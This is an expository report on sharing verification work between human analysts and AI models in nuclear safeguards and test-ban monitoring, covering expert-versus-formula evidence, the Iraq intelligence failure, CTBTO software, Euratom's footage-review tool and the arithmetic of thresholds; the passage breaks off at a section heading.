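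Judging that a state is cheating hardly meets either condition. Confirmed violations are few, and each state hides things in its own way. The truth can also take years to come out, so an analyst may retire without learning whether any such judgement was right.

These grades don't settle whether a person or an algorithm should do the work. According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms beat people at very regular tasks because people's attention lapses. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting casks may well miss one in the 40,000th picture. At the other extreme, a state's intentions are a poor subject for an algorithm as well as for intuition. An algorithm needs a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases, and there are too few known cases of cheating to supply either.

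### The record of experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert forms an overall judgement of a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines a few facts. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and they predicted such things as success at college and how likely a patient was to be violent. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

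William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas and experts in 2000. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the experts' share of wins at no more than 5 per cent. Grove's count puts it at nearly 6 per cent, which is only slightly better for the experts. The ties are weak support for using experts, because a formula that does equally well is usually cheaper.

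One reason for the result is that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from the personality tests of 861 patients whether each was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that reproduced how they weighed the eleven test scales. On new patients the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's weighting consistently. By the same logic, a model trained on one analyst's labels might outperform that analyst on similar pictures.

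The evidence against expert judgement is weaker for verification than it looks. Most of Grove's studies came from psychology and medicine, and the tasks generally offered weak or noisy cues. Kahneman and Klein take the results to mean that people do badly in such environments, and add that the formulas were often wrong too. People seem to do better where the cues are stronger. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing patients were rarely superior to a doctor's judgement, although it covered few studies. No rule in any comparison both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than the doctors did. A rule that did better on one measure generally did worse on the other, as happens when someone changes a model's threshold.

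### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the classic argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts well whether a certain man will go to the cinema this week, and then he breaks his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs because they are rare. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the formula.

A pond reviewer might have a fact of the same kind. The model detects no cask leaving the hall on Tuesday evening, but the reviewer knows that the lamps were out. Anyone can check whether the lamps were out, and that plainly affects whether the model could have detected a cask. A feeling that the operator has been "a bit off lately" can't be checked in this way, and it has no plain bearing on what the model could have detected.

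Unfortunately, experts tend to see too many broken-leg exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the problem in 1989, and CogSci Summaries, an online collection of article digests, quotes them: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Overall accuracy was higher when the judge relied on the formula alone. This evidence concerns clinicians, and analysts may be more restrained, but an organisation shouldn't assume so.

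In a hypothetical example, a model sorts 1,000 discrepancies into those that need following up and those that don't, and gets 900 right. Two reviewers can reverse its decisions, and their overrides can help or harm.

| | Decisions reversed | Rightly | Wrongly | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Sparing reviewer | 20 | 16 | 4 | 912 |
| Eager reviewer | 150 | 45 | 105 | 840 |

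Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, because each wrong one cancels the gain from a right one. Only three in ten of the eager reviewer's overrides are right, so accuracy drops by six points. The reviewer still shows some skill, since random overrides would be right one time in ten. The reviewer also corrects nearly three times as many of the model's errors as the sparing colleague, and will probably remember those 45 successes.

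However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and in verification a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, reopening a file that the model closed is worthwhile whenever 20*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the reviewer is right. That means *p* must be above about 5 per cent. Closing a file that the model flagged is worthwhile only when *p* > 20(1 − *p*), or above about 95 per cent.

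If all 150 of the eager reviewer's overrides reopened files, they would prevent 45 misses, which are as bad as 900 false alarms, and add only 105 false alarms. The organisation should welcome this reviewer if it has the staff to follow up. If all 150 closed files, they would prevent 45 false alarms but cause 105 misses, which are as bad as 2,100 false alarms. The evidence that people override too often is therefore a stronger reason to restrict dismissals than to restrict further questions.

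### How analysts misread the trucks in Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. They estimated the stock at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year, and said that production had resumed. But through 2001 they had found no evidence of large-scale production. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production.

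President Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. The US WMD Commission (2005) reported in *Case Study: Iraq* that the new view of Iraq's chemical weapons had rested mainly on satellite images of trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs that they associated with chemical weapons. The most important was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts also noticed unusual security patterns and, at at least one site, graded topsoil that suggested an attempt to hide something.

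From these signs the analysts built a chain:

1. Samarra-type trucks are present at suspect sites.
2. Their presence indicates chemical weapons activity.
3. There are so many of them that the weapons must already be with Iraq's forces.
4. For that to be so, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step is an observation. If each of the other three had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of being right when the step before it was right, the conclusion would have a 51 per cent chance of being right. The Commission complained that analysts built one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward.

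The tanker had once been a good cue but no longer was by 2002, and the analysts had received no feedback that could have revealed the change. The Commission notes that the trucks might have been there to supply water or put out fires. After the war, the agency responsible for satellite imagery re-examined its pictures of the Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the sites with the strongest signs, this time alongside interviews with former commanders there. It concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and logistics.

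The analysts also believed the shipments were increasing. They began to see more of them in March 2002, when the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and the suspect weapons sites. Until 2000 the satellites had mainly supported military operations over the no-fly zones, and during 2001 and 2002 collection on Iraq's weapons programmes more than doubled. Many analysts didn't know how much the coverage had changed, and the people who ran the collection hadn't made it clear. The Commission writes, in what it admits is a slight oversimplification, that the analysts saw more trucks because the United States was photographing the sites more often, not because the Iraqis were using the trucks more.

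Its more cautious formal finding is that the observed increase "may have been" the result of increased collection. Satellites hadn't regularly covered Al Musayyib, because nobody had connected it with chemical or biological weapons, so analysts had no earlier level of activity to help them judge whether the increase was real.

Dividing sightings by the number of pictures would have exposed the problem. If trucks visit a depot on one day in five, ten pictures taken on different days will show them about twice, and fifty pictures about ten times. Sightings rise fivefold although activity at the depot has not changed. The rate is 20 per cent both times, but an analyst can calculate it only if someone passes on the number of pictures.

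*A desert mirage* (Diamond, 2004) describes a satellite photograph, taken a year before the invasion order, of trucks lined up beside a bunker in Iraq's western desert with canvas over their cargo. The canvas could have been hiding chemical shells, but canvas also protects almost any cargo from sand. Recommendations to pay Iraq's weapons more attention led to more pictures, which showed more trucks and so increased the suspicion. The same thing happened to the doctor who spread typhoid on his rounds and then saw his diagnoses confirmed.

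Other evidence did little to restrain the analysts. None of the reports from human sources about renewed production was rated highly reliable. One described a castor oil factory that could make sarin, a nerve agent. The analysts knew that castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, and decided that the plant could probably make both. They also vividly remembered that in 1991 the agencies had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far ahead of their estimates. The Commission thinks that it was reasonable to suspect afterwards that Iraq was hiding weapons, but that the suspicion became a presumption, and that some analysts eventually treated contrary evidence as further proof of concealment.

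The Commission does not dispute that the trucks were there. Photo interpreters are good at recognising a tanker from above, and the error was in inferring what the tanker was for. A model trained on pictures from the 1980s would have learned the same outdated association and found the trucks faster. It would also have reported a rising count unless someone had supplied the number of pictures it was receiving.

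### Sceptics and defenders

In *Meat Versus Machines*, Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that the armed forces take the superiority of human intuition on faith when they should test it. They argue that expert intuition is least reliable in complex and uncertain situations, where defenders of human control say people are at their best, because experts can't learn the cues. They say war seldom offers stable conditions or prompt feedback, which could also be said of verification. They also think that newer methods that let a model learn from very few examples have weakened the claim that people do better where data are scarce.

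They are right about the burden of proof. Their optimism about machines applies less well to safeguards, because it rests partly on the idea that a military AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them. A safeguards model can't learn from misses that nobody discovers, and neither can an inspector who closes the file and never hears about the mistake. They do concede that expert intuition may yet prove to be a real human advantage.

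The engineer M.L. Cummings, as summarised by Gerras and Hill, argues that machines excel at predictable, repetitive tasks, while people can adapt and draw on a wide range of experience when circumstances change. Klein's narrower claim is easier to defend. He regards the ability to recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, realise that a patient's symptoms match nothing they know and start a deliberate search for the cause.

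Much of the disagreement over expert intuition goes away once noticing that something is odd is separated from explaining it. A person can learn what is normal at a plant from thousands of ordinary days, without ever seeing a confirmed violation, but will learn very little from those days about what an oddity means. The interpreter who remembered the discs in Iraq was right that he had seen them before, but he had no idea what they were. An organisation can take an expert's surprise seriously and still ask for evidence before it accepts an explanation.

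### A test for a single judgement

A manager who wants to know whether to rely on a particular judgement can work through four steps:

1. Write the judgement down as a claim that could turn out to be false. "A cask left the hall on 14 March" will do. "This operator is evasive" won't, until the analyst has said what would show it.
2. Count how often in the past two years the analyst learned whether such a claim was true, and how long it took. Count the cases that the analyst dismissed separately. If nobody ever checked those, a clean record means very little.
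3. Find out whether the judgement influenced the evidence that later seemed to confirm it, for example by prompting extra pictures or inspections.
4. Give the analyst 50 old cases with known answers that he or she hasn't seen, and slip in ten of them a second time. Compare the score with that of the simplest rule anyone can think of, and look for different answers to the same case. A lead of two or three cases may be luck.

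An analyst who does clearly better than the rule, and answers the repeated cases consistently, has earned some trust on that judgement only. For many of the most serious questions, such as whether a state means to build a weapon, there won't be 50 cases with known answers. The manager should then be willing to open an inquiry on a hunch, but should not close one or support an accusation on that basis until the analyst can point to a fact that a colleague can check. In 2002, for example, a colleague could have first asked how many pictures the satellites had taken.

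## Choosing which tasks go to the model and how the work is shared

Once an organisation knows which of its analysts' judgements deserve trust, it can decide which tasks to give to a model. The choice depends on how well models do each task and on what people can still see afterwards. Test-ban monitoring has a long record on both, since software has done the first pass through the data for more than twenty years and analysts' corrections go into a database where staff can count them.

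### How the CTBTO shares the first pass

At the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna, analysts work between two automatic stages. The CTBTO had 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321 at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An earthquake or explosion sends out waves that reach each station at a different time. A program tries to group the detections that came from the same event by looking for a place, time and size that would explain them. It produces three lists of events, about one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts work from the six-hour list, deleting false events, correcting real ones and searching for events the program missed. After further quality checks, the results become the Late Event Bulletin. Events in it that meet a stricter standard make up the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Another program then screens out events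 that look natural or non-nuclear, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*.

Many of the events the software proposes turn out to be false. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 587,407 events from ten years of one-hour lists with the Late Event Bulletin and found no valid match for more than 58 per cent. Analysts rejected only some of the unmatched events themselves, because they start from the six-hour list, and the software has already dropped others by then.

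Analysts also add a large share of events by hand. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) counts 167,966 events that analysts added between January 2010 and November 2022, or about 36 a day. These made up 27 per cent of the Late Event Bulletin, or 36 per cent when the lists are matched another way. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* (Ali and Alamneh) puts the share of events added by scanning at 17 to 21 per cent. The figure depends on the method and the bulletin.

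Most of the added events are small, with magnitudes around 3.5, but some are larger. Wang and colleagues traced one of magnitude 4.4 off Chile. Eight seismic stations detected it, but the software identified the wave type correctly at only one. The event appeared on the one-hour list, was missing from the next two, and reached the bulletin only because an analyst restored it. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was smaller, at magnitude 4.1. The automatic lists included that test and the five that followed, so the Chilean case shows that a sizeable event can drop out of the lists, but not that a nuclear test is likely to do so.

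Analysts miss events too. *Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic* (2017) reports that the Reviewed Event Bulletin had lacked 50 to 70 per cent of the valid events in earlier aftershock sequences. The bulletin had 38 events for the North Atlantic sequence. A program searched for signals that resembled the known ones, and analysts who reviewed its suggestions added 26 more. Aftershocks are an unusually hard test because hundreds of similar signals arrive close together, but the missed events still show that an analyst-reviewed list is an imperfect standard for testing a program.

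### Turning a judgement into a formula

Analysts reject many events because stations that should have detected them recorded nothing. If the software places an earthquake near a sensitive station that was working normally and picked up no wave, the earthquake probably didn't happen. The software ignores stations that detected nothing when it builds an event, so it can combine unrelated detections from distant stations into an earthquake that never took place.

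Cohen and colleagues turn the analysts' reasoning into a formula that scores each proposed event. Physics and past data give the probability *π* that a particular station would detect the event. The score adds log *π* for every station that did detect it and log(1 − *π*) for every working station that didn't, along with terms for how well the arrival times and wave sizes fit. If two silent stations each had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real event of that size, both would miss it only about one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), so the score drops sharply.

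They then tested the method on 61,658 events from a later year, with the threshold set so that the filter kept 95 per cent of the valid ones. A simple model that used only depth, magnitude and station counts removed 30 per cent of the false events. With the new scores, it removed 59 per cent. A more complex model using the same scores removed 72 per cent, but it is harder to inspect. Such filtering could save analysts a lot of time, which matters because the CTBTO has agreed to a budget with no nominal growth for 2026 and 2027.

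Noticing that something is missing is easy to automate when physics predicts what should be there. An equation can predict which stations should detect an earthquake, but not how many filing cabinets an engineering office should contain.

The filter also removes some real events. If 42 per cent of that year's events were valid, as in the whole dataset, discarding 5 per cent of the valid ones would lose about 1,280 real events in a year, or three to four a day. The labels came from the analysts' bulletin, so any real event the analysts had missed was labelled false, and the model may have learned to reject others like it.

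Cohen and colleagues left location out of the final decision because a state that knew where the filter was more likely to reject events could test a weapon there. Including location might have made the filter more accurate.

### What NET-VISA changed

The older software at the data centre builds events by testing combinations of detections against hand-tuned rules. NET-VISA, a newer program, learns probabilities, such as how often each station misses a wave or reports a false one, largely from the analysts' bulletin. It then uses them to search for the set of events that best explains all the detections together.

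*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the older software. The effect on the finished bulletin was much smaller. Since January 2018, analysts have first worked through the older program's list and then reviewed the additional events NET-VISA found. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared periods of 1,200 days before and after the change. The Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day, and the number of events analysts found by scanning rose by 17.9 per cent.

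The two results are compatible. The 60 per cent figure comes from comparing one program with another, while the 4.6 per cent figure measures what NET-VISA added to a bulletin in which analysts were already adding many of the missing events. The second figure is more useful to a manager because it describes the program and analysts working together. It comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. An increase in earthquakes is an unlikely cause, since the older program's list became slightly shorter over the same period.

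A program that learns where earthquakes usually happen might overlook an explosion elsewhere. Methods that match new signals against a library of old ones have this weakness, and *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* gives it as one reason monitoring agencies have been slow to adopt them. NET-VISA reduces the problem by assigning some probability of an event to every place on Earth. In a trial on data from 2013, the location of that year's North Korean test lowered its score by only 12.7 points, to 821.5. A weak explosion with few detections would score much lower, so the same deduction would matter more.

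The CTBTO introduced NET-VISA cautiously, as an extra source of suggestions. In that role, the program could waste an analyst's time but couldn't hide an event the analyst would otherwise have seen. This caution also has a drawback, as Ali and Alamneh, whose data run to the end of 2024, still recommend building NET-VISA into the automatic stage. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, 2025) describes work to extend the program.

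### Perfect scores on simulated spectra

Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at a characteristic energy. An inspector can estimate how enriched uranium is by holding a detector against its container and recording a spectrum, which is a count of the rays at each energy. According to *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025), the IAEA is adopting the M400, a portable detector, as its main field instrument for this. The M400 has four crystals, each divided into an 11-by-11 grid. Berkeley Lab notes that the sharpness of the readings can vary substantially within a crystal.

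Developers seldom have measured spectra for every material in every kind of container, so they often train models on simulated ones. If the same simulator produced the training and test spectra, any error in the simulated detector, container or background radiation will be in both sets. The test can't reveal such an error, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model will work on measured spectra.

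Suppose a simulator gives every container a steel wall 5 millimetres thick, and the model learns to estimate enrichment from the strength of the uranium-235 signal. In the field, some containers have 8-millimetre walls. The extra steel absorbs about 30 per cent of the gamma rays, so the model estimates 3.5 per cent enrichment for uranium enriched to 5 per cent. This is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use.

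An operator could exploit the shift by putting uranium enriched to about 6.5 per cent behind the thicker wall, where it would give the reading expected for a declared enrichment of 4.5 per cent. An inspector who knows that walls differ will measure the wall's thickness and correct for it. The model can make the same correction only if someone gives it the thickness.

For *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification*, researchers trained four models on one dataset and tested them on twelve others, with different distances, shielding and backgrounds, to see whether they would fail. Bae and Hu, in *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments from M400 CZT gamma spectra*, drew on a large number of measured spectra. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* uses software for a narrower task, optimising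 how the detector is used, and the software can work with whatever analysis code the inspector already has. This can shorten measurements considerably, and specialists still know how to check the enrichment calculation.

A manager who hears that a model got a perfect score should ask how it performed on measured spectra from facilities that supplied none of its training data, and should ask someone to try to fool it with an altered container.

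### Satellite images and open sources

Far fewer measurements exist for satellite images and open-source text. In *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (2024), Parada, Martindale and colleagues explain how models could help with both but give no accuracy figures.

The main use of models on satellite images is to detect change. A program compares two pictures of a site, pixel by pixel or object by object, and marks the differences. It will find a small extension that an analyst might overlook. It may also mark snow and longer shadows, and it can't identify a new building as a workshop or a canteen without labelled examples, which only an expert can prepare. Parada and colleagues point out that there are few historical cases to label, that sensitivity limits access to some of the images, and that a state can take many routes to a weapon. The next secret plant may therefore not look like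 earlier ones.

Schörnig's *AI for Arms Control* describes a proof-of-concept model that learned to distinguish copper mills from uranium mills, which would be a useful skill for an analyst. Such a model might still confuse either with something it had never seen, as the IAEA's experts did with the cotton mill in Syria.

States can also alter the evidence. A Swedish agency once hid a government organisation's headquarters in aerial photographs by covering the buildings with images of trees and fields. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could now use AI to forge satellite images, to conceal its own work or incriminate a rival. They also think models could help detect such forgeries.

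The volume of satellite images is a stronger argument for automating searches of whole countries than for automating the review of images the IAEA has chosen to acquire. The IAEA acquired 556 images in 2017 and 1,951 in 2019, but the number stayed close to 1,800 a year from 2021 to 2023, or about five a day. Studying one properly can take hours, but analysts can at least look at them all, which they can't do with every image of a whole country.

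No team could read all the available text. IAEA analysts rely on exact terms to search for relevant publications, so they can miss an article that describes centrifuge work in unexpected words. The IAEA has built prototypes that predict how relevant a new document is and sort documents by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle.

Large language models can search by meaning and summarise what they find, but their answers are sometimes fabricated. One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a library and gives them to the model along with the question, so the analyst can check the answer against them. This doesn't help if a passage is fake. A model that ranks passages by relevance will put a well-made forgery near the top because it is about exactly the right subject.

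### Whether AI only matches patterns

The 2025 IAEA workshop report states that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data". In 2022, Schörnig called AI a black box that should only support human inspectors. Both descriptions fit the model that scores the pond pictures. It can't consider why the hall was busy on a holiday, and its score comes without reasons.

They fit newer systems less well. Multimodal models work with both images and text, and agents are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching the web, reading a page and deciding what to look for next. The workshop report itself says that multimodal models can give useful results with very few labelled examples, which matters because the field has so few. It suggests using them to look for unexpected movements in surveillance footage. An agent could look up the public holiday and the refuelling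 schedule, the facts that made the busy hall suspicious. Whether the agent gets such cases right and leaves a record that an analyst can check matters more than whether this counts as reasoning.

To find out how well AI systems perform verification tasks, an organisation has to test them on those tasks. The workshop report recommends that the IAEA build its own benchmarks for satellite images, but it contains no results for multimodal models or agents. High scores on general tests are a good reason to run a trial but can't replace one, because general tests don't include an operator who is trying to mislead the system.

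Famous cases would make a poor benchmark because their outcomes may be in a current model's training data. Asked about a large textile complex in Al-Hasakah, for example, the model could reproduce the known answer without analysing the evidence. The organisation needs cases from its own files that have never appeared in public, including some in which the suspicious explanation was wrong. It should also plant false material for an AI agent to find, since a state could do the same.

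Results may start to appear soon. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its safeguards symposium of 9–12 November 2026 lists AI deployment and the oversight of AI tools among the topics.

### Five ways to share the work

Accuracy is only one factor in deciding which tasks to give a model and how to share the work. With the same model, analysts can use most of their expertise or almost none of it, depending on who sees what and in which order.

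1. The model filters, and people see only what it flags. This saves a great deal of time. Analysts still use their skill on the flagged items, for example to recognise a reflection on the water. They lose the judgements that depended on everything else, such as noticing an odd ladder in a picture with no cask, and they gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary week looks like.

2. The model ranks, and people see everything. Analysts meet the likeliest items while they are fresh, and no item disappears. The arrangement saves time only if they go faster towards the bottom of the list. If they stop halfway, the ranking has become a filter without anyone having chosen a threshold. Ranking also breaks up the order of events. A reviewer who sees pond pictures by score can no longer watch a week unfold, and may miss that two harmless pictures came just before a third.

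3. The person reads first, and the model second. The analyst forms a view without knowing the model's and keeps practising the whole skill. The model then catches lapses of attention, such as a cask in the 40,000th picture. This preserves the most expertise, but it takes at least as long as working without a model.

4. Both work in parallel, and someone settles the disagreements. If the person and the model each miss one item in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they share a blind spot, as analysts and a model trained on their labels easily can, the figure can be as high as one in ten. Parallel work keeps the analyst's judgement independent and produces a useful record of who was right, but only on the cases where they differed. It also needs a third person's time.

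5. The model acts alone on routine items, and people audit a sample. Finding duplicate frames or failed cameras is suitable work for this. People's expertise survives only in the audit, so the organisation should use it for tasks where it can afford to lose the skill.

An organisation can combine these ways of sharing the work, using different ones for different parts of a job. At the CTBTO, analysts check every event on the automatic list and then use a second program to look for more events. For validating open-source information at the IAEA, Parada and colleagues favour running models in parallel with expert analysis because this gives the agency an alternative assessment.

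### Choosing between them

Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Inspecta!*, asked eight former inspectors and other specialists which inspection tasks were the most tedious or prone to error. The answers included reviewing surveillance footage and checking spent fuel. To check spent fuel, one inspector leans over the pool with a viewing device and reads out what they see, while a second writes it on a map. The researchers were designing a digital assistant and gave priority to tasks where help would make a large difference and the technology was mature.

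Those are sensible criteria for finding work that inspectors would gladly hand over, but they don't cover what happens when the assistant makes a mistake. An organisation should therefore consider five more things before choosing an arrangement.

The harm from a missed event depends partly on whether anything else would catch it. A filter is easier to accept where a seal or a radiation detector records the same event, and people should see more of the data where nothing else does.

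If the volume of data is low enough for staff to review everything, there is little reason to have the model filter it first, and the model can work after the staff or in parallel with them.

Labelled examples are easy to overcount. Sixty pictures of five cask moves are closer to five examples than to sixty, because the twelve pictures of each move show the same cask in the same light. A model trained on few independent examples shouldn't be used to filter what people see.

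If a task needs outside context, the organisation can give the model facts that are known to matter, such as the refuelling schedule or the thickness of a wall. If nobody knows in advance which fact will matter, as with the cotton mill, the organisation should use the model's score only to flag the item for an analyst.

Over several years, an operator trying to evade detection may learn from the IAEA's questions which activities attract attention, and use this to look for the model's weak points. A fixed filter is particularly vulnerable to this. It is harder to plan around people who check unpredictable parts of the remaining data.

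The criteria give different answers for two common tasks.

| Criterion | Fuel-pond footage | Search for undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | High, but a seal or detector may record the same move | Very high, and often nothing else would catch it |
| Volume | 52,560 pictures a year from one camera | Manageable for chosen images, enormous for a whole country |
| Labelled examples | Many ordinary cask moves, almost no diversions | A few known plants, all different |
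| Need for outside context | Low for spotting a cask, higher for explaining it | High from the start |
| Adversary who adapts | Controls the lamps and what stands in front of the camera | Chooses the place, the buildings and the technology |

### Fuel-pond footage

The organisation can let the model filter footage of the pond for casks, because the task is repetitive, ordinary examples are plentiful and people's attention lapses. The same program can find duplicate and missing frames on its own, under audit. A simple query can then compare every detected move with the operator's declaration.

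But the reviewer should get more than the flagged pictures. An hour of footage on either side of each one would show what people in the hall were doing before and after the move. When the lamps fail or something blocks the camera, the reviewer should see the whole period, regardless of the model's scores. The reviewer should also get some unflagged stretches, in their original order, so that someone can still notice a ladder in the hall or a lot of activity on a holiday.

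Missing something in the footage is more serious if the pond's seals and detectors aren't working, or if the state could turn spent fuel into a weapon quickly. In either case, the organisation should pay for a person and a model to review the footage in parallel, at least for days when a source other than the camera shows that the crane was in use.

### A search for undeclared sites

A search for undeclared sites involves two tasks, the first of which is to find places worth a closer look. If an analyst examines a country of 500,000 square kilometres in squares of 25 square kilometres, there are 20,000 squares to check. At two minutes each, a single pass would take about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. One analyst can't repeat that every month, so a model has to do some of the filtering.

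The image model is a poor filter because it has few examples to learn from and the state has chosen what the site looks like. The organisation should therefore treat it as one source of leads among several. Analysts need time to follow up their own ideas, as the photo interpreter did with the discs in Iraq, and leads from open sources and trade records should not have to pass through the image model first. Outside information matters too, and Parada and colleagues note that some of the IAEA's investigations into undeclared activities began with information from third parties.

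The second task is to work out what a particular site is. There are few enough candidates for the analyst to go first. Before seeing the model's score, the analyst should write down what the site might be and what would show that idea to be wrong. An AI agent can then look for an innocent explanation by searching for the builder's name, the machine suppliers and old photographs of the site. The analyst checks each source and decides whom to ask.

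If the model flags nothing in the 20,000 squares, the organisation has learned only that nothing in them resembled the examples the model was given. The organisation should not record this as evidence that the country has no secret plant until it has measured how often the model finds kinds of sites that were not among those examples.

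## Setting the threshold and checking what the model discards

When a model filters the data, experts never see what it discards, so they can't use their experience or hunches to catch what it missed. An organisation can lower the threshold so that the model discards less, and it can have people search part of what the model still discards. Euratom faces both choices now, because its new review tool discards about 98 per cent of the events that inspectors used to check.

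### How Euratom's inspectors train their tool

Euratom's inspectors check surveillance footage from across the European Union in a video review room in Luxembourg. Their usual software flags any change in an area they have outlined in the picture, whether a worker or a cask is moving through it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, wanted a model to flag only relevant activity.

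There were few labelled pictures to train a model with. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira began in a laboratory with synthetic pictures and a small number of real ones (*Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, 2022). Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (2023) that facilities differ so much that each task needs its own training, and that the footage is too sensitive to send to an outside firm for labelling. They therefore built the labelling into the inspectors' ordinary review, an idea also raised at the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020).

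The finished tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, produces a separate model for each camera and each area of interest in its view. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, combine a large vision model, already trained on other pictures, with a small classifier that learns the particular task. Training of this kind generally goes as follows:

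1. The vision model turns each surveillance picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists.
2. An inspector labels a few pictures as relevant or irrelevant, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups.
3. The program copies each label to pictures that closely resemble the labelled one. This is label propagation.
4. The program asks the inspector about the pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most, usually those it scores near the middle. This is active learning.
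5. The inspector repeats the last three steps until the results look right.

The inspector's labels can bring mistakes into the model as well as expertise. If an inspector wrongly labels a trolley under a tarpaulin as irrelevant, label propagation may apply that label to every similar trolley.

Training the tool is quick and uses limited data, and is followed by a long period of testing with the inspectors, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026). Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU. In the one example the centre gives, the tool reduced the number of events for close review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, "while still spotting everything that matters".

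Neither the centre nor the abstract of the 2026 technical paper gives a miss rate to support that claim, though the abstract mentions a validation campaign at the inspectorates. The drop from 700 events to 11 measures only the work saved, and wrongly discarding events would also increase that saving.

### What the published scores measure

The IAEA's published figures don't show how much a model misses at a given threshold. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, trained a model to find spent-fuel casks in 2,384 pictures from 23 cameras at five facilities. On 475 test pictures it reached a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent. This score combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with sensitivity, the share of real casks that the model flags, over the whole range of thresholds, but an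 inspectorate uses only one. The same model might miss 2 per cent of casks at a low threshold and 20 per cent at a high one.

The test pictures also appear to have come from the same 23 cameras as the training pictures, so the score may be too optimistic for a new facility. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) report that a later model for following casks at power stations with CANDU reactors, a Canadian type, was "far superior" to motion detection. Their summary gives no figure for misses.

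Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), from four American national laboratories, treat robust validation as necessary for such tools to deliver their promised benefits. For Euratom's tool, that would mean publishing, for each camera, how many relevant events people found in the complete footage and how many of those the model flagged. Small counts would still leave a lot of doubt. If a camera had 11 relevant events in the test period and the model flagged all 11, the model's true miss rate for that camera could be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

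### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that one item in 10,000 is relevant, and that a very good model flags 99 per cent of the relevant items and 1 per cent of the others. Nineteen cameras that each take a picture every ten minutes record about a million items in a year.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
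| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About one flag in a hundred is real. The share of flags that are real is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Perfect sensitivity would hardly change this share here, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about one flag in eleven real.

The discards look very safe by comparison, with one relevant item in nearly a million, but this is mostly because relevant items are rare. A model that flagged nothing would be correct on 99.99 per cent of its discards, so a manager should ignore overall accuracy and ask how many of the relevant items the model found.

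### What a lower threshold costs

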